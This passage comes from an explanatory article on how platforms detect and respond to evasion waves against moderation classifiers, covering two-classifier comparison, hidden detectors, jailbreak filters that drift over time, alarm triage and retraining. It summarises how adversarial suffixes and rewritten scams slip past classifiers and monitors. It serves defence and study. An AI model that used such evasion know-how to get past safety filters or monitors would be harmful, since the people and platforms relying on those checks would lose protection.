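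*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, no one can work out a classifier's new accuracy without assumptions about what changed, and these must be strong enough to fix the probability of each label for each new item. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem. More unlabelled items give a more precise picture of the items but don't reveal their labels.

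Engineers commonly make one of two assumptions, and evasion can break both:

- **Covariate shift.** The mix of posts changes, but any given kind of post is as likely to be violating as before. This helps only if the new posts resemble some in the old data, and a newly invented disguise may not.
- **Label shift.** The share of violating posts changes, but violating posts look the same as before. Operators who rewrite their posts make this false.

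Garg and colleagues also propose a method that estimates accuracy as the share of items on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a level chosen from old labelled data. On ordinary changes in image and language data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On the invented platform, it would count a scam scoring 0.01 as correctly classified because the classifier was confident, so the estimated accuracy would not fall. The researchers acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some kinds of change.

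The theorem still applies when a second classifier is added. Instead of assuming that the first classifier still works, we assume that the two don't fail on the same posts. This assumption is often more plausible, but it can also be wrong.

### A monitor that missed successful attacks

Leong's main benchmark included machine-optimised suffixes whether or not they had fooled a classifier. For a separate test, Leong kept only 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe, and ran them through a monitor for each of the four classifiers, 40 times each.

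DeBERTa's own monitor missed the change in 38 of the 40 runs. Eighteen of the prompts scored about 0.01, like the harmless prompts before them. The same 1,000-character limit as in the main benchmark cut off the suffixes of the other four, so DeBERTa scored them 0.75 or higher. Those four high scores should have made the change easier to detect.

Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary prompts, so the attack on DeBERTa mostly failed to carry over. Llama Guard's monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of the 40 runs, always because scores had risen, so monitoring a second classifier's scores is not a reliable fix.

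The test is small, and its 40 runs are not independent because they all reused the same 22 prompts. Leong does not treat the results as detection rates, but they show that an attack that is nearly invisible in one classifier's scores can be obvious in another's.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same input

Comparing DeBERTa's score with Llama Guard's on each prompt can reveal some of these evasions. Leong attacked 100 harmful prompts, and 49 ended with a DeBERTa score below 0.5 (two had scored that low before the attack). The comparison flagged 37 of the 49, using a threshold for the gap between the scores that only 5% of unaltered prompts exceeded. When Leong instead added random suffixes of the same length to the same prompts, the comparison flagged only 6, so it was not merely reacting to gibberish.

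The table also shows three other choices of second classifier. For the two general-purpose language models, a simpler rule flagged a prompt if the language model scored it at least 0.5 and DeBERTa scored it lower.

| Second classifier | Evading prompts flagged, of 49 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37 | 5% of unaltered prompts, by design |
| Text-Moderation | 46 | 5% of unaltered prompts, by design |
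| GPT-4o-mini | 41 | 0.7% of harmless prompts |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 0.6% of harmless prompts |

Text-Moderation did well even though it shares DeBERTa's architecture and Leong fine-tuned both on the same dataset. Leong found no clear advantage in choosing a second classifier of a different design. That result may not extend to scams rewritten in fluent, vague language, because the suffixes exploited peculiarities of DeBERTa, whereas a well-disguised scam might confuse any classifier. Leong's evidence on rewording is thin, since only one of 30 harmful prompts fell below 0.5 when a language model repeatedly paraphrased them to lower DeBERTa's score. GPT-4o-mini flagged that one.

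In another test, GPT-4o-mini was the main classifier and GPT-4.1 the second. The comparison flagged only 1 of 50 harmful prompts, because both models scored the content as harmful, with average scores of about 0.8. This was not a gap in protection, since the prompts had not evaded the main classifier. The result shows that the comparison detects evasion of one particular classifier, not harmful content in general. It would also fail to flag content that evaded both classifiers.

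### Using the comparison on a million posts

Leong recommends measuring how often the classifiers disagree on ordinary traffic, setting the alarm level accordingly, and responding to sustained disagreement. Single disagreements are not enough because, on the invented platform, a second classifier like GPT-4o-mini would flag about 6,900 innocent posts and 840 of the platform's ordinary missed violations each day. A wave of 2,000 posts scoring 0.01 would add about 1,670 flags, a rise of 22%. If the daily count normally varies by 10%, a daily CUSUM with the earlier settings would take about four days to detect the rise.

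At Llama Guard's false-alarm rate of 5%, the platform would flag about 50,000 posts on an ordinary day. The wave would add 1,510, or 3%, too few to notice. A second classifier with few false alarms is therefore more useful here than one that catches slightly more of the wave.

Clustering the flagged posts would be faster than counting them. If the operators use five versions of their message, each version gains about 14 flagged copies an hour and reaches 100 in about seven hours. Scams that score 0.01 fall outside the near-threshold band, so the search can be narrowed with the list of disagreements instead.

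At the prices Leong recorded, scoring a million posts costs about $33 with GPT-4o-mini and $300 with GPT-5.1. Both models are old now, and Leong withdrew the figures for newer ones because of a fault in the test. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 evading prompts in English but only 31 of them in Spanish.

A badly configured second classifier can also fail without an error message. Some language models generate hidden reasoning before they answer. When Leong limited three such models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), they used all 16 on reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned a valid score for at least 99. A system that treats an empty reply as "safe" would never report a disagreement, so the platform should count missing scores and treat them as failures.

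An adversary who knows about the comparison can weaken it.

### A detector hidden from the start

Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect framework splits an item's features (its measurable properties) between two classifiers before deployment. Half go to a visible predictor that makes every decision, and the other half go to a hidden detector whose output never affects what users see. People who probe the system can therefore learn only about the predictor.

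The argument contradicts the usual advice to use every informative feature. Suppose legitimate posts come from old accounts and contain trustworthy links, while malicious posts do neither. If the classifier checks both features, a patient attacker will learn to imitate both, and the new posts will look exactly like legitimate ones. If it checks only the account's age, evasion is easier, but the attacker cannot learn from its decisions that links matter. Many attacks will then combine an old account with a suspicious link, and a detector that checks links will label these posts differently from the classifier.

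To build the two classifiers, the researchers rank the features by how well each separates the classes, then assign them alternately to the predictor and the detector. The alarm and the labelling that follows it work as in MD3, except that the running average tracks how often the two classifiers disagree. The alarm goes off when that average moves more than three standard deviations from its level in the training data.

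The researchers tested the framework on an artificial dataset and three real ones: mouse movements by humans and bots, phishing sites, and handwritten zeros and eights. In each simulation, an attacker probed the deployed classifier and then sent only items it was likely to pass with confidence. The table gives accuracy over a stream of 20,000 items, with the attack starting halfway through.

| Dataset | Never retrained | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every item labelled |
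|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing sites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 missed all four attacks because the items fell outside the uncertain region that it monitors. Predict-Detect found all four and needed labels for only 2.5% of items. In longer simulations with five successive attacks, Predict-Detect signalled five changes on every dataset, while MD3 signalled no changes on two datasets and two changes on each of the others.

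These figures come from the version that divides the features again after each attack. Keeping the original division usually gave slightly lower accuracy, but it avoids moving hidden features into the predictor, where attackers could learn about them. Hiding fewer features made little difference to accuracy, though hiding only 10% caused extra alarms on two datasets. The researchers suggest hiding 25% to 50% of the important features.

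The predictor loses some accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On phishing sites, a classifier with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two classifiers that split the features was 92.1% accurate and made more than twice as many errors. The loss was only 0.1 percentage points on mouse movements and 0.3 to 1.0 points on two spam collections and a set of network intrusions. A platform should measure this loss on its own data before splitting its features. Leong's approach avoids the loss by leaving the main classifier intact, but attackers can then probe every feature that classifier uses.

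The main simulations were also easier than the situation on the invented platform, because half of their items were malicious. If two classifiers each err independently on 8% of items, they disagree on nearly 15% of ordinary traffic, which would hide a wave that makes up 0.2% of traffic. Disagreements are still useful for choosing what to label. In an artificial stream where 5% of items were malicious, people could label only 25 items after an alarm. A random sample was 4% malicious. When up to half of the sample came from items on which the classifiers disagreed, 48% of it was malicious.

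A newer method measures disagreement without dividing the features. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible decision rules. A monitor draws predictions from that range and raises an alarm if they differ from the classifier's usual predictions more than they did on familiar data. The method is designed to ignore harmless changes, and the researchers tested it on medical records and images with no attacker present. All of its predictions depend on the same earlier layers, so a disguise that works on those layers would probably produce no disagreement.

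### New attacks on AI chat systems

AI companies face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations. The jailbreaks were partly simulated, so the dataset is a realistic reconstruction of ten months of attacks rather than a log of them. The researchers drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 real examples on a sharing website, using changes in users' votes to estimate how popular each example was on a given day. They also added harmful requests to most of the jailbreaks.

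A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then had the current filter label each week's new prompts and trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this weekly retraining cut missed attacks from 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

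Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so the filter recognised most new ones before they had changed much. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With human labels for only the first week, the self-trained filter caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a filter that was never retrained.

Self-training fails against an attack that fully evades the filter, because a filter that scores the attack as harmless also labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues tested a self-trained filter on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the training data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer from the chatbot, the filter caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

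Their second method, active monitoring, needs no labelled attacks because it tests what a prompt does:

1. A moderation service checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. If not, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the same surrounding text and sends the results to a small chatbot.
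4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same automated attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is too high for automatic retraining, so the researchers suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for analysts. It also depends on the moderation service to recognise harmful answers, so it can miss jailbreaks when the service fails to do so.

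The 0.3% figure is less encouraging for evasion waves than it looks, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the filter or adapt to it. Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly, but the people changing them were trying to get past chatbots' safety training. In an evasion wave, people are trying to get past the filter itself. Active monitoring is more useful for a social platform, which could similarly check what a post leads to, such as the page behind its link.

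### Wrong with high confidence

A classifier can also fail without an attacker, in a way that its scores do not show. Many classifiers take embeddings from a larger language model as input. If engineers update that model, the embeddings change, and the classifier may no longer classify them correctly.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings of news comments. The noise reduced how often the classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. But the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. The noise pushed many comments to the wrong side of the decision boundary without moving them closer to it, so their scores stayed near 0 or 1.

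The researchers describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but their formula adds noise of 0.02 separately to each of roughly 900 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The combined noise has a length of about 0.6, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may produce different changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses than that tiny updates cause the collapse.

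A well-calibrated monitor would probably detect a 14% drop in average confidence across all traffic, which is large by the standards of the score tests, although Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence would not reliably reveal the failure. The greater danger is that engineers would see an average confidence of 0.73 and assume the classifier was still mostly right. They can avoid this by running the classifier on a fixed set of labelled posts after every update. A second classifier would help only if it used different embeddings, since otherwise one update could break both.

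## Deciding whether an alarm is an attack, and responding

An alarm from any of these monitors means only that something has changed. A new model version, a football final or a chain letter can set off the same alarms as an evasion wave, and each calls for a different response. Comparing the signals usually narrows down the causes within minutes, and labelling about 100 well-chosen posts can confirm the cause within hours.

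### What each cause does to the signals

| Cause | Scores | Catches | Reports | Near-threshold band | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion wave | Fall among known-bad sources | Fall, or stay flat if the abuse is new | Rise within a day or so | Grows, unless the disguise lowers scores much further | New ones, mostly below the threshold |
| Growth in abuse | More high scores | Rise | Rise, but by a smaller share than catches | Grows in step with catches | Larger ones, mostly above the threshold |
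| New model version | Shift in every group at the moment of release | Jump either way | Rise if recall falls | Jumps either way | Same texts with new scores |
| Raised threshold | No change | Fall at once | Rise | Changes, because it covers a new range | Same texts, but more copies survive |
| Product launch | Shift in one part of the product | Change either way there | Often rise there | Often grows there | Template text from the new feature |
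| News event | Shift for posts on the topic | May rise, partly by mistake | Rise, many of them invalid | Often grows | Shared headlines and quotations |
| Viral copying | Pile up at the text's own score | Flat, unless the text scores above the threshold | Few or many, depending on the text | Grows if the text scores there | One very large cluster, mostly from old accounts |
| Organised false reporting | No change | No change | Rise, against a few targets or from a few accounts | No change | None among the posts |

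A single column isn't enough to identify a wave. Catches also fall and reports also rise after a platform raises its threshold. In early 2025, just after Meta had raised thresholds and relaxed some rules, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in one quarter to 366 million in the next, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall was due to the higher thresholds. Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved and that the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged. The digital-rights group SMEX objects that Meta now measures prevalence under the looser rules, so posts that used to count as violations may no longer count. A team can make the same error when it compares labels from before and after a rule change.

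A platform with good logs can rule out its own model releases and threshold changes as the cause of an alarm in minutes. Ruling out a model change is harder if the platform gets its scores from another company. OpenAI has warned users of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the model, and that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

Faulty data can also look like an attack. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor of error rates can't distinguish faulty data from a real change in what the model should learn. If the invented platform's link reader stopped working, scam posts would lose one of their most suspicious features and their scores would fall. Unlike most attacks, such a fault affects every group of posts in the same minute.

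Viral copying can produce many more posts than an attack wave. Stein and colleagues saw chain letters reach 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes. On the invented platform, 1% of a day's posts would be 10,000, five times the size of the scam wave. Stein and colleagues also found that fuzzy text matching works well on chain letters because the people passing them on don't try to disguise them.

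Finding an innocent cause doesn't rule out an attack, because the two can coincide. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's work against abuse, says new attacks are likely when a product launches or when the amount an attack can earn rises. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to mine it on the company's cloud computers without paying.

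### How much several alarms prove together

Bayes' rule turns alarms into a probability:

odds of a wave after the alarms = odds before × P(alarms | wave) ÷ P(alarms | no wave)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a wave is under way on 1% of days on the invented platform, so the odds before any alarm are 1 to 99. The platform's records give these rates for three daily alarms.

| Alarm | Goes off on days with a wave | Goes off on other days | Likelihood ratio |
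|---|---|---|---|
| Falling scores among known-bad sources | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Growth of the near-threshold band | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Reports rising against catches | 50% | 5% | 10 |

The score alarm alone raises the odds of an attack to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. Multiplying those odds by the band alarm's likelihood ratio raises the probability to 80%, and doing the same for the report alarm raises it to 98%.

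The 98% is far too high, because multiplying assumes that the alarms go off independently. If they did, all three would go off together on 0.006% of ordinary days, or once in 46 years. But a single engineering fault can set off all three. For example, an unannounced model update can reduce recall without any attack by lowering the scores of scam posts. Known-bad sources then score lower, more posts land in the band below the threshold, the classifier catches fewer scams, and users report the ones that get through.

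Suppose such faults set off all three alarms on 0.5% of ordinary days. The alarms also go off together more often during waves than independence implies, because a large wave tends to trigger all of them and a small one none. Suppose the joint rate during waves is 40% instead of 24%. The likelihood ratio is then 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80 instead of 4,000, and the probability of a wave is 45%.

Checking the logs helps more than adding another alarm of the same kind. If a log check would catch four out of five of these faults and it finds none, the joint rate on ordinary days falls to 0.1% and the probability of a wave rises to 80%.

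These figures are rough because a team rarely has enough history to measure how often the alarms fire together. At a rate of 0.5%, a year of ordinary days would contain about two triple alarms, and one year in six would contain none. The result depends just as much on the base rate. The 45% probability before the log check would be 81% if waves were under way on 5% of days, and 14% if they were under way on 0.2%. A platform's own history tends to understate the base rate, since it includes only the waves that someone noticed. Despite this uncertainty, a probability of 45% is more than enough to justify a few hours of labelling.

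### Labelling 50 suspicious posts and 50 others

The team draws ten posts at random from each of the five suspicious clusters. For comparison, it draws 50 posts from the rest of the near-threshold band, matched by language, part of the product, time of day and score. It shuffles all 100 so reviewers don't know which group a post came from. Two reviewers can label them in about two hours, during which the operators publish about 170 more scam posts.

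Suppose the day's clusters contain the 2,000 scam posts and 170 posts by users who quote the scam to warn others, for a total of 2,170. The reviewers find violations in 46 of the 50 posts from the clusters and 6 of the 50 others.

| Group | Violating | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious clusters | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Rest of the band | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6% to 24% |

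The difference is 80 percentage points, with an interval of 64 to 88. Chance can't plausibly explain this, and neither can strict reviewing, because strict reviewers would have flagged more of the comparison posts too. Since all the posts were still up, the clusters contain between about 1,760 and 2,100 missed violations. If only 5 of the 50 posts had been violations, the clusters would have looked like the rest of the band, and the team could have treated them as a fan campaign or a joke.

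The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat near-duplicates as independent. If reviewers misread the rule that applies to one message, they will mislabel all ten copies. An expert should therefore check each of the five texts separately. Evidence that one operator sent the posts has to come from the accounts, links and timing, because the labels don't show it.

The sample can't be used to estimate prevalence. Violating posts make up 52% of the 100 labelled posts but only 0.3% of live posts. Pinterest's method of weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection wouldn't fix this, because the team gave the 987,000 live posts outside the band no chance of selection. The sample would look the same whether those posts contained 500 violations or 50,000. The team should mark these labels in its database so nobody later mixes them with labels from the random sample.

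### Choosing a first response

The table compares five possible first responses on the invented platform. It assumes that the whole wave is in one language, that a twentieth of the other posts in the band are in that language, and that reviewers can label 500 posts a day.

| Response | Time needed | Innocent posts affected per day | What the operators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the clusters | Minutes | 170 | These versions no longer work |
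| Lower the threshold to 0.60 in that language | Minutes | About 340 | A score of 0.70 no longer gets through there |
| Limit the clusters' reach | Minutes | 170, less severely | Little, until they notice that nobody is responding |
| Review every post before acting | Over four days for one day's clusters | Very few | Nothing until removals begin |
| Retrain the classifier | Days, including tests | Unknown until tested | Many versions fail at once |

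Removing the clusters is accurate, but the operators can get around it with a sixth version. Lowering the threshold also catches new versions that score between 0.60 and 0.80, and it shows whether the pile-up moves with the threshold, but it wrongly catches twice as many innocent posts. Reviewing every post is the most careful response but much too slow, although review works well for a cluster of 100 posts.

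Limiting the reach of posts reveals the least to attackers. Stein and colleagues report that Facebook let suspected phishing accounts see their own messages but hid them from everyone else. An operator who checks from the sending account has no reason to rewrite anything. Bursztein similarly advises platforms to keep feedback to a minimum, delay it as long as possible and never return confidence values. The platform can combine these ideas by limiting the clusters' reach as soon as the alarm looks credible, keeping the limit in place while reviewers label the sample, and then removing the posts in one batch.

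Penalties for accounts should wait longer than action on posts, because the same scam text can come from stolen accounts, fake accounts, or real users who are merely annoying others. Facebook returned stolen accounts to their owners, deleted fake ones, and tried to educate the real users. Bursztein says attackers also sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished.

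### A 2% error rate today or 1% tomorrow

Stein and colleagues argue for accepting 2% false positives today instead of 1% tomorrow, but their argument depends on what the rate means, and they don't define it. Suppose it means the share of affected users whom the response treats wrongly. If the attack grows from 1,000 affected users today to 100,000 tomorrow, acting today harms 20 people and waiting harms 1,000. Because tomorrow's filter halves the error rate, waiting harms more innocent people whenever the number of affected users more than doubles overnight.

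Acting quickly is still better on the invented platform, even though the wave there doesn't grow. If 2% of a filter's 2,000 daily removals are wrong, using it today removes 40 innocent posts. Waiting for the better filter would keep those 40 up but also leave nearly 2,000 scam posts up for another day.

The answer changes if the rate means the share of all innocent posts that the filter removes, the usual statistical definition. Two percent of 990,000 innocent posts is 19,800 wrongful removals a day to stop 2,000 scams, and even the better filter would wrongly remove 9,900. Facebook's argument therefore supports quick, narrow responses, such as removing a cluster, but not a quick filter that applies to everyone.

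### Wrongly affected users and their appeals

Lowering a threshold for one segment during a crisis can lead to mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an example in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta reduced the confidence its systems needed to remove violent and graphic content originating in Israel and Gaza. In November, those systems removed an Instagram video of injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near a Gaza hospital. They also automatically rejected the user's appeal, because Meta's classifiers had rated the video as very likely to break the rules. The user then appealed to the Board, and Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board selected the case.

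No person had reviewed either the removal or the appeal, and the Oversight Board suggested that the lower threshold might have made the problem worse. The classifiers had high confidence, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. Either way, an appeal to the system that made the mistake is of little use. Meta also kept the lower thresholds after the emergency had ended and had not restored the old ones by 11 December.

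Meta reduced the harm by withholding strikes, the penalties that can lead to suspension, when its systems automatically removed copies of known videos. The Oversight Board called this helpful but insufficient. It also objected to Meta keeping the restored video out of recommendations to adults, because the video was of public interest. Limiting reach can therefore also do harm. Secrecy makes the limit useful against spammers but worse for other users, who can't appeal against a limit they don't know about. A limit of a few hours, while reviewers label the sample, is much easier to defend than one with no end date.

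On the invented platform, a person should review every appeal against an emergency measure. If one in ten of the 340 innocent users appeals, reviewers get 34 extra cases a day, about an hour's work. Appeals won't help the other 306 users, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the removed posts and restore any group they find innocent. The scam's operators may file thousands of appeals to overwhelm reviewers. Grouping appeals by text lets a reviewer decide most of these at once, as long as someone separately reads those from users who say they were quoting the scam. The platform should also give each measure an end date and withhold strikes until it has confirmed who was responsible.

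### When to retrain

Retraining is the slowest response, but it can stop versions of the scam that nobody has written yet. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining after every alarm with retraining on a fixed schedule, in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data and data on network intrusions and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times.

On the artificial data, with a model that didn't learn between retrainings, the schedule did better than the alarm policies after a sudden change. Its accuracy averaged 70.3%, compared with 61.8% for a policy that retrained when recent errors passed a limit and 61.4% for one that used a statistical test. The error-based policy used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change, reacting to noise. The alarm policies did slightly better when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, but the difference could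 have been due to chance.

These results support retraining on a regular schedule and using alarms to trigger extra retraining, a combination that Dasari proposes but didn't test. The study used simple linear models and assumed that correct labels arrived immediately. Labels arrive later during an evasion wave, so retraining only when an alarm fires would be even riskier. The self-training that kept up with slowly changing jailbreaks isn't a safe substitute, because the classifier would label the rewritten scams as harmless.

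Sadeghian and colleagues instead allow retraining only if a detector has found a change, enough labels are available and performance has measurably fallen. If any condition isn't met, the system alerts people and keeps the current model. It first tries each new model on a small share of traffic, and restores the old one if the new one does worse. On 13 data streams, this policy didn't perform best overall. When retraining took few resources, simpler policies that retrained frequently did best, and removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining took more resources, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, but only within certain ranges of resource use.

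No attacker was trying to corrupt those streams. Bursztein reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, attackers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". A platform that trains on user feedback therefore has a stronger reason to test each new model than these results suggest.

### Which posts to retrain on

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) links monitoring directly to the choice of training posts. The system tracks changes in wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of all posts that are toxic but missed. It retrains the classifier if any of seven measurements passes its limit. This rule suits monitors that detect different problems, but if each measurement had a 3% false-alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, at least one would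 occur in 19% of ordinary periods.

Each update uses 800 labelled posts:

- 280 toxic posts with the lowest scores
- 200 posts that attack people's identity and that the classifier is likely to miss
- 200 harmless posts with the highest scores
- 120 posts on which the classifier is least certain

The update is quick because it trains only a small set of added weights and the classifier's final layers. The researchers tested it on Civil Comments, a collection of news comments, training on earlier comments and testing on those from 2017. They also adapted a classifier trained on one set of toxic comments to DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

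| Test | Recall without update | After a random, balanced update | After the DriftGuard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |

The gains are promising, but three problems make them hard to interpret. First, the researchers retuned the updated models' thresholds on new data but kept the old model's threshold, which was set on old data. Part of the gain may come from the new threshold, which a platform can change without retraining the model. Second, the published figures imply that the random update was tested on data with a different share of toxic posts, so the last two columns may not be comparable. Third, the reported accuracy and recall imply that the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71% on DynaHate, though it stayed near 21% on Civil Comments.

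DriftGuard also provides little evidence that alarms work without labels. On Civil Comments, measurements of wording, uncertainty and scores stayed within their limits, and every measurement that triggered the update needed labels. On DynaHate, uncertainty and scores did trigger it. The tests used stored data with labels already available, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that delayed labels and adversaries still need study.

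Clusters could supply the missing labels. An update of this kind needs 480 violations that the classifier missed. To find that many during the wave, reviewers on the invented platform would have to label about 160,000 random live posts, but only about 520 posts from the suspicious clusters. However, all 480 would be copies of five messages, so the classifier might learn little beyond those messages. *FARM* (2026) describes a malware classifier that adapts quickly from a few examples but retrains fully only after collecting at least 100 samples of a new kind. The platform could likewise wait for enough examples of a new scam before retraining fully, but it should count distinct versions rather than posts.

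In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) address the related problem that a classifier can lose its ability to detect old disguises as it learns new ones. They disguised toxic and harmless comments in nine ways, including inserted symbols, look-alike characters, abbreviations and irrelevant words. A classifier trained on one disguise often did no better than chance on another. ContiGuard learns the nine disguises one after another. A language model adds notes on what each comment probably means, training focuses on features that separate toxic from harmless comments, and the system revisits a few examples of earlier disguises.

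| Method | Average accuracy after all nine disguises |
|---|---|
| Training on each disguise in turn | 78.3% |
| Training on all the data at once | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without replayed examples | 84.7% |

The notes contributed more than the replay. Training on a fifth of the data took about nine minutes per disguise, and the system still performed well, so computing time needn't delay a response. But the researchers supplied thousands of labelled examples of each disguise and told the system when a new one began. ContiGuard therefore doesn't help a platform decide when to retrain. Its accuracy is also far too low for automatic removal on the invented platform. If it made mistakes equally often on toxic and harmless posts, it would remove more than 130,000 harmless posts a day.

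Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, use the similarity among incoming texts to adapt a detector of AI-written text without new labels. The adapted detector found 93.3% of texts altered to escape detection, while the commercial detector Pangram found 27.0%. A scam filter would still need people to label the clusters, because messages in fan campaigns also resemble one another.

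Bursztein recommends running a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic before it goes live, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content. The invented platform should add the five scam texts and the warnings that quote them to that collection. It should also keep blocking the clusters until the new model catches the scams by itself, because otherwise the operators could go back to a version that works.

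## Testing the warning system before relying on it

A monitor that has never raised an alarm may be broken, or there may have been nothing to detect. To find out, the team can replay past waves of evasion and measure how early each indicator would have gone off. It can also plant harmless posts to find the smallest wave each indicator detects. The team also has to count false alarms across the whole system, because 150 monitors produce far more than one does.

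### Replaying past waves

A replay runs an indicator over old logs as if the wave were happening now. The analyst chooses a wave that reviewers have since confirmed, starts a few weeks before it, and moves forward hour by hour, giving the indicator only what the platform knew at that hour. The lead time is the time between the first alarm and the day the labels showing the problem came back, not the day the sampled posts went up.

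A replay of a past wave can easily include later information accidentally. Suppose a scam operation used new accounts and links, and reviewers added them to the list of known-bad sources two weeks later. If the analyst replays the wave with today's list, the scam posts count as known-bad from the first hour and the score alarm goes off at once, but it does not go off with the list as it stood at the time of the wave.

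In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much a similar mistake can matter. Using files from a 2.5-year period, they trained a malware detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, it detected 72% of malware when trained with the labels available at the time, but appeared to detect 91% when trained with labels collected months later. The files were in chronological order in both tests, and only the training labels differed.

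To avoid this, the platform needs to record both when each event happened and when the platform learned of it. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (2021) describes a public database that stores both dates so researchers can reconstruct what was known on a given day. Delays in the data also reduce lead time. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead but takes a week to arrive, which leaves one week of warning.

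The dates in this table are invented. Lead times are in brackets.

| Wave | Began | Score alarm, known-bad sources | Near-threshold band alarm | Report alarm | Labelled samples showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old links, new wording | 2 March | 3 March (14 days) | 4 March (13 days) | 5 March (12 days) | 17 March |
| New accounts and links | 11 May | None | 12 May (13 days) | 13 May (12 days) | 25 May |
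| Sales pitch moved into an image | 6 July | None | None | 10 July (10 days) | 20 July |
| Small wave, old links | 14 September | 21 September (21 days) | None | None | 12 October |

The score alarm missed half the waves, so its average lead time depends heavily on how misses are counted. When only the waves each indicator detected are averaged, the score alarm has the longest lead time, at 17.5 days against 11.3 for reports. Counting a miss as zero lead time gives 8.8 days for scores, 8.5 for reports and 6.5 for the band. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* (2009) deals with the same problem by giving every undetected outbreak a delay of 28 days.

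An alarm during a wave may also be a coincidence. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* (2018) describes a way to check. The researchers ran each detector on medical records with and without a simulated epidemic, and counted an alarm as true only if it was missing from the run without the epidemic. A platform can do the same by deleting the confirmed scam posts, and the reports about them, from a copy of the log and running its detector on both versions.

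Replays probably overstate the system's performance, because the archive contains only waves that somebody noticed. If user reports revealed most of them, the report indicator will look more effective than it is.

### Planting harmless test posts

Most platforms have too few confirmed waves to show how small a wave an indicator can detect. Health departments have the same problem with outbreaks. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) avoided it by adding simulated cases to real daily counts from hospitals near Seattle. They created 310 outbreaks of 5 to 50 cases, lasting from 1 to 32 days, and started each one on 183 different dates in 2004. They set all six detection methods to raise an alert once every 100 days on average when no simulated cases had been added.

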